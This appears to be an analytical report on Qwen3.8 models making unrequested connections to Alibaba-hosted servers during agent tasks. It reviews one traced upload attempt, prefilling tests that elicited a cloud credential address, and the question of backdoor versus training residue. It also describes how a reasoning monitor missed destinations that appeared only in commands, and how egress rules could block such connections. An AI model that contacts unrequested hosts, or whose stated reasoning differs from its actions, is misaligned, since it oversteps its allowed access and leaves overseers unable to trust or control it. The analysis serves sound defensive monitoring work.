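Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that the upload command included only a fixed test string, not the file list and DNS settings that the model had just read. If the network had been open, the receiving service would have received the machine's internet address and the time of the connection, but no information about the files.

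Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the same prompt produced a normal detection rule when Cohere reran it. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) repeats Cohere's estimate that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts. That estimate is rough because Cohere published one trace. If it saw exactly one attempt in 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000.

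### What happens when a tester starts the command

An event this rare is hard to study, so Cohere used a shortcut called prefilling. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, the tester can write the beginning of a command, have the model finish it several hundred times, and count how often each ending appears.

Cohere first had the model complete the opening of its own command. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model wrote 169.254.169.254, an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere read this as an attempt to get credentials, though its sandbox had none. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to a file, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common such host was an Alibaba file proxy, which fetches files for programs.

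Most of the second increase occurs because a `curl` command with an option for saving a download also needs an address to download from. If every watchlist host appeared in a completion with a web address, those hosts made up about one in eight of the addresses before the change (0.5% out of 4%) and one in four after it (23% out of 92%). This doubling is uncertain, because 0.5% of a few hundred completions is only one or two.

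Franzen objects more generally that these tests measure how the model responds to deliberate cues, so they can't show how often it would attempt a connection by itself. Cohere's published script only has the model continue text from just before the address, and doesn't run anything. Cornelißen counts 64 generated addresses in the released material, including placeholders and hosts belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

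The original upload attempt happened without prefilling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), so the criticism of the prefilled tests doesn't apply to it.

### Five further measurements

By early November, five other groups had published measurements of their own.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, searched its records of past tests and found requests to the Alibaba proxy from three Qwen3.8 models and none from the Qwen3.7 models. Nobody had prompted these requests, so they are better evidence of ordinary behaviour than a prefilled command. Some of the invented addresses contained dates from a period when the models may have been in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

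Zenity, a security company, repeated Cohere's prefilling on a larger scale, generating 93,000 completions under varied prompts. The Alibaba address appeared in 253 of 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same family, and in none of those from two Qwen3.6 models. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. Together with the Vals AI search, it suggests that the behavior began with version 3.8.

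In a rerun published by sai.science, the models worked in a sandbox. Flash-Next invented web addresses in five of 20 runs and the 27B model in three of 20, and a few of the resulting requests were for the Alibaba host. The samples are small, so the two models may well behave alike. The rerun recorded no upload attempts in 170 runs, and sai.science published the full record of each run.

The newsletter forumai reported the most detailed experiment. Its researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times in a sandbox with the network blocked and gave it a fake 403, the standard response a web server sends to refuse a request. The model then called the Alibaba proxy in 74 runs (14.5%). Its reasoning in those runs never mentioned Alibaba, the name of the bucket, or the Chinese name of Alibaba's cloud service.

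The blog int8 compared how four models completed a web address in a `curl` command, with 100,000 completions from each. The Qwen model was the older Qwen3.5-9B, so the results describe what the family tends to write but can't directly explain the Qwen3.8 requests. Qwen3.5-9B named Alibaba Cloud 13 times as often as GLM-4-9B, whose Chinese developer has no cloud business of its own. But the Qwen model named OpenAI's servers about as often as Alibaba's. The two American models mostly wrote `example.com`, an address reserved for examples.

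| Measurement | Model | Condition | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, evaluation runs | Flash-Next | Benchmark tasks, no prefilling | The unrequested behaviour | Under 1 in 100,000 calls |
| Cohere, prefilled | Flash-Next | A `curl` command with a download option | A host on the watchlist | 23% of completions |
| Zenity | 27B | Prefilled commands, varied prompts | The Alibaba address | 0.8% of completions |
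| sai.science | Flash-Next | Sandbox rerun | Any invented address | 5 of 20 runs |
| sai.science | Flash-Next and 27B | Sandbox reruns | An upload attempt | 0 of 170 runs |
| forumai | 27B | A faked refusal | A call to the Alibaba proxy | 14.5% of runs |

### Why the rates differ so widely

The results run from under 0.001% to 25%, but they don't contradict each other. They answer different questions.

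Much of the gap comes from how often the trigger occurs. In ordinary use, a model only sometimes needs to fetch a page, and its request is only sometimes refused. The forumai researchers supplied the refusal, and Cohere's prefilled tests went further by supplying most of the command, so less was left to chance.

The unit matters as well. Cohere's low figure is a share of calls, while forumai's is a share of runs, and one run can contain dozens of calls. Suppose that one ordinary run in 1,000 meets a refusal of the kind forumai faked, and that a run has 20 calls. Both numbers are invented. The rate per call would then be

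0.145 × 0.001 / 20 ≈ 0.000007,

or about 0.7 in 100,000. A model that calls the proxy in one of every seven runs under forumai's conditions could therefore stay below one in 100,000 calls in everyday work.

The groups also counted different actions. Requesting a page through a proxy is a download, whereas Cohere reported an upload, and nobody else has published an unprompted upload of that kind. The sai.science result is only weak evidence against Cohere's, because with no uploads in 170 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.7% of runs. If each run had 20 calls and uploads occurred once in 100,000 calls, the chance of an upload during the rerun was only about 3%.

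Zenity's count of zero for Qwen3.6 looks harder to reconcile with int8's results for Qwen3.5, because Qwen3.5 is the older model. The results probably differ because Zenity looked for one particular address, while int8 counted Alibaba Cloud in general. A model can be trained on a lot of text about Alibaba Cloud without learning that address.

### A planted behaviour or a residue of training

Cohere says it can't determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. If it was left over from training, Alibaba might have trained the model in practice environments that used Alibaba's cloud, and the model might now repeat requests that worked there.

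The model tried to send data to a server owned by Alibaba, the company that made it, after examining the machine and writing that it would use no tools. This could suggest deliberate design, but training on Alibaba's own infrastructure would produce the same destination. The mismatch between reasoning and action is also weak evidence, because forumai found a similar gap in requests that carried no data about the page. Targeting cloud credentials isn't specific to Qwen3.8 either. In int8's comparison, 226 completions named the same address for access keys, and four of them asked for the credentials themselves.

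The evidence for a residue is more specific. All 74 proxy addresses in the forumai experiment followed the template of a signed storage link, which gives temporary access to a stored file. None contained any part of the address of the page the model wanted. A proxy needs that address to fetch the page, so these requests were useless for the task, and they would have been nearly useless for spying too. The proxy addresses look memorised. The dates that Vals AI found in such addresses are also consistent with a model copying links from its training data.

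The forumai researchers then identified neurons, small computing units in the network, that were involved in the behaviour and switched them off at different moments. Switching them off while the model reasoned made no clear difference (it called the proxy in 17 of 128 runs, compared with 14 without the change). Switching them off while the model wrote the address reduced the calls to zero. The model therefore seems to choose the destination as it writes the command, rather than following a plan that it left out of its reasoning. This fits a habit learned in training, although a developer who planted the behaviour deliberately could presumably produce the same pattern.

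Several developers offered a third explanation for Cohere's case, that the model was trying out the activity its rule was supposed to detect. According to Franzen, one developer who writes detection rules for a living argued that a harmless trial can provide a baseline for judging the rule. This would explain why the model examined the machine, but not why it chose an outside bucket. Franzen also points out that the task concerned downloading and running a script, which the model didn't attempt.

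VentureBeat, the news site Franzen writes for, later sent a harmless request to the bucket's address, and Alibaba Cloud replied that no such bucket existed. That is some evidence against the theory that it was a working collection point, but the bucket may have existed earlier, when Cohere ran its test. Cohere hasn't established who controlled it, if anyone did.

Cohere also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells its own models to governments and businesses as an alternative to models like Qwen, and its post promotes its security services. After developers asked for evidence, Cohere released the trace and a script. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that one initial sceptic reviewed the material and saw strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no sign of a backdoor or deliberate concealment. According to Cornelißen, the trace ends before the result of the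 upload command.

Alibaba could settle some of this, but it had made no public statement by October 27. It had not replied to questions from VentureBeat and The Register, and Reuters tried to reach the company outside business hours but couldn't.

On this evidence, the connections are much more likely to be a residue of training than a planted behaviour. Outsiders can't prove this without records that only Alibaba has: the practice environments, the data from them and the ownership of the hosts. They also can't rule out a planted behaviour by running more tests, because testers see only how the model behaves under the conditions they think to try.

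An innocent cause wouldn't make the requests safe. Even an empty request gives the host's operator the machine's internet address and the time of the request. If a host that now refuses these requests started answering them, its operator could put instructions for the agent in the reply.

### What the reasoning revealed and what the destination revealed

Companies often monitor agents by having a second model read their reasoning. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the most troubling part of the case was that this monitoring would not have prevented the connection attempt (林, 2026, *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*). Cohere wrote in its post that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary."

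In the forumai experiment, such a monitor would have missed the destination, which appeared only in the command. The model wrote that it would try a cached copy of the page in about 30 of the 74 runs, and a mirror (a copy on another site) in about 30 others. In ten, it mentioned a proxy in general terms. A monitor that looked for attempts to get around a refusal could still have flagged most of these runs.

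As another way around the refusal, the model sent the page's full address to r.jina.ai, a public service that fetches pages for agents, 47 times. In 42 of these cases, its reasoning mentioned the service beforehand. Searching the reasoning for outside hosts would have found these 42 calls but none of the 74 calls to Alibaba, while a log of attempted destinations would have included both the r.jina.ai and Alibaba calls.

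It makes more sense to sort alerts from such a log by what each request carried than by the host's country. The requests to r.jina.ai disclosed what the model was reading, which might be a private link, while the requests to Alibaba did not. An operator who sorted by country would look at the Alibaba requests first, even though they revealed less.

The log must also include failed attempts. Cornelißen notes that Cohere discovered the upload only because it could see blocked calls. In a container with no route out, a command may fail at the DNS lookup, before any connection begins, so a log of completed connections would be empty. The record of the model's commands and the log of DNS queries would still contain the hostname.

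### Refusing hosts that nobody named

Blocking the known Alibaba host covers only forms of the request that someone has already seen. The forumai researchers needed three rounds to suppress the behaviour inside the model. When they blocked one form, the model switched to others, such as an unencrypted address, a `curl` command or an address that began with capital letters. A standing instruction in the agent's instruction file failed to stop the requests in a side-by-side test under conditions that set them off.

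The developer Rachid Chabane describes a different rule, which one agent program has adopted. The program may contact an outside host only if the host's name already appears in the user's messages, in a tool's result or in the file that states the agent's goal. A name that appears only in text the model wrote doesn't count. The permitted hosts are something like a tool's declared destinations, but they come from the conversation instead of a manifest.

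The developer of a tool that blocks unrequested connections by Qwen models examined 187 such requests from controlled tests and found no earlier source in the conversation for any of their hosts. A rule that requires such a source would have refused all 187 without a list of suspicious hosts, and it doesn't depend on why the model made the request.

The rule has gaps. The program permits subdomains of any named host, so one mention of a cloud storage domain would permit every bucket under it, including an invented one. An attacker can plant a hostname in a web page, and the rule will permit it once the agent has read the page. A check that sits only in the agent's page-fetching tool also misses `curl` commands run in a shell, as in Cohere's case, so the check belongs at the egress proxy, which all the traffic has to pass through.

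### Connections made while the task was running

The Qwen requests went to undeclared destinations during the task, which is one of the four cases set out earlier. An ordinary allowlist blocks such requests, so the time limit would not have blocked any more of them.

They also came from a different part of the system. Suppose the agent that sorts the customer comments runs on Qwen3.8-27B, and Hugging Face refuses a request from `fetch_model`. The model might then write its own `curl` command to send a request to the Alibaba proxy. That connection would come from the container that runs the agent's shell, where the manifest for `fetch_model` doesn't apply. A monitor that watched only the tool's container would record nothing unusual.

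For the same reason, the measured rates can't be used to estimate how often tools connect after they finish. Those connections come from timers, background threads and programs that keep running after the call ends, so changing the language model wouldn't affect them.

Connections that a tool opens after returning its result are also harder to trace than those a model opens with a command. When a model writes a command, the operator can read the destination in the tool call log, next to the time and the task. If `fetch_model` opens a connection ten minutes after returning its result, the model hasn't written a command, so the destination appears only in the network records.
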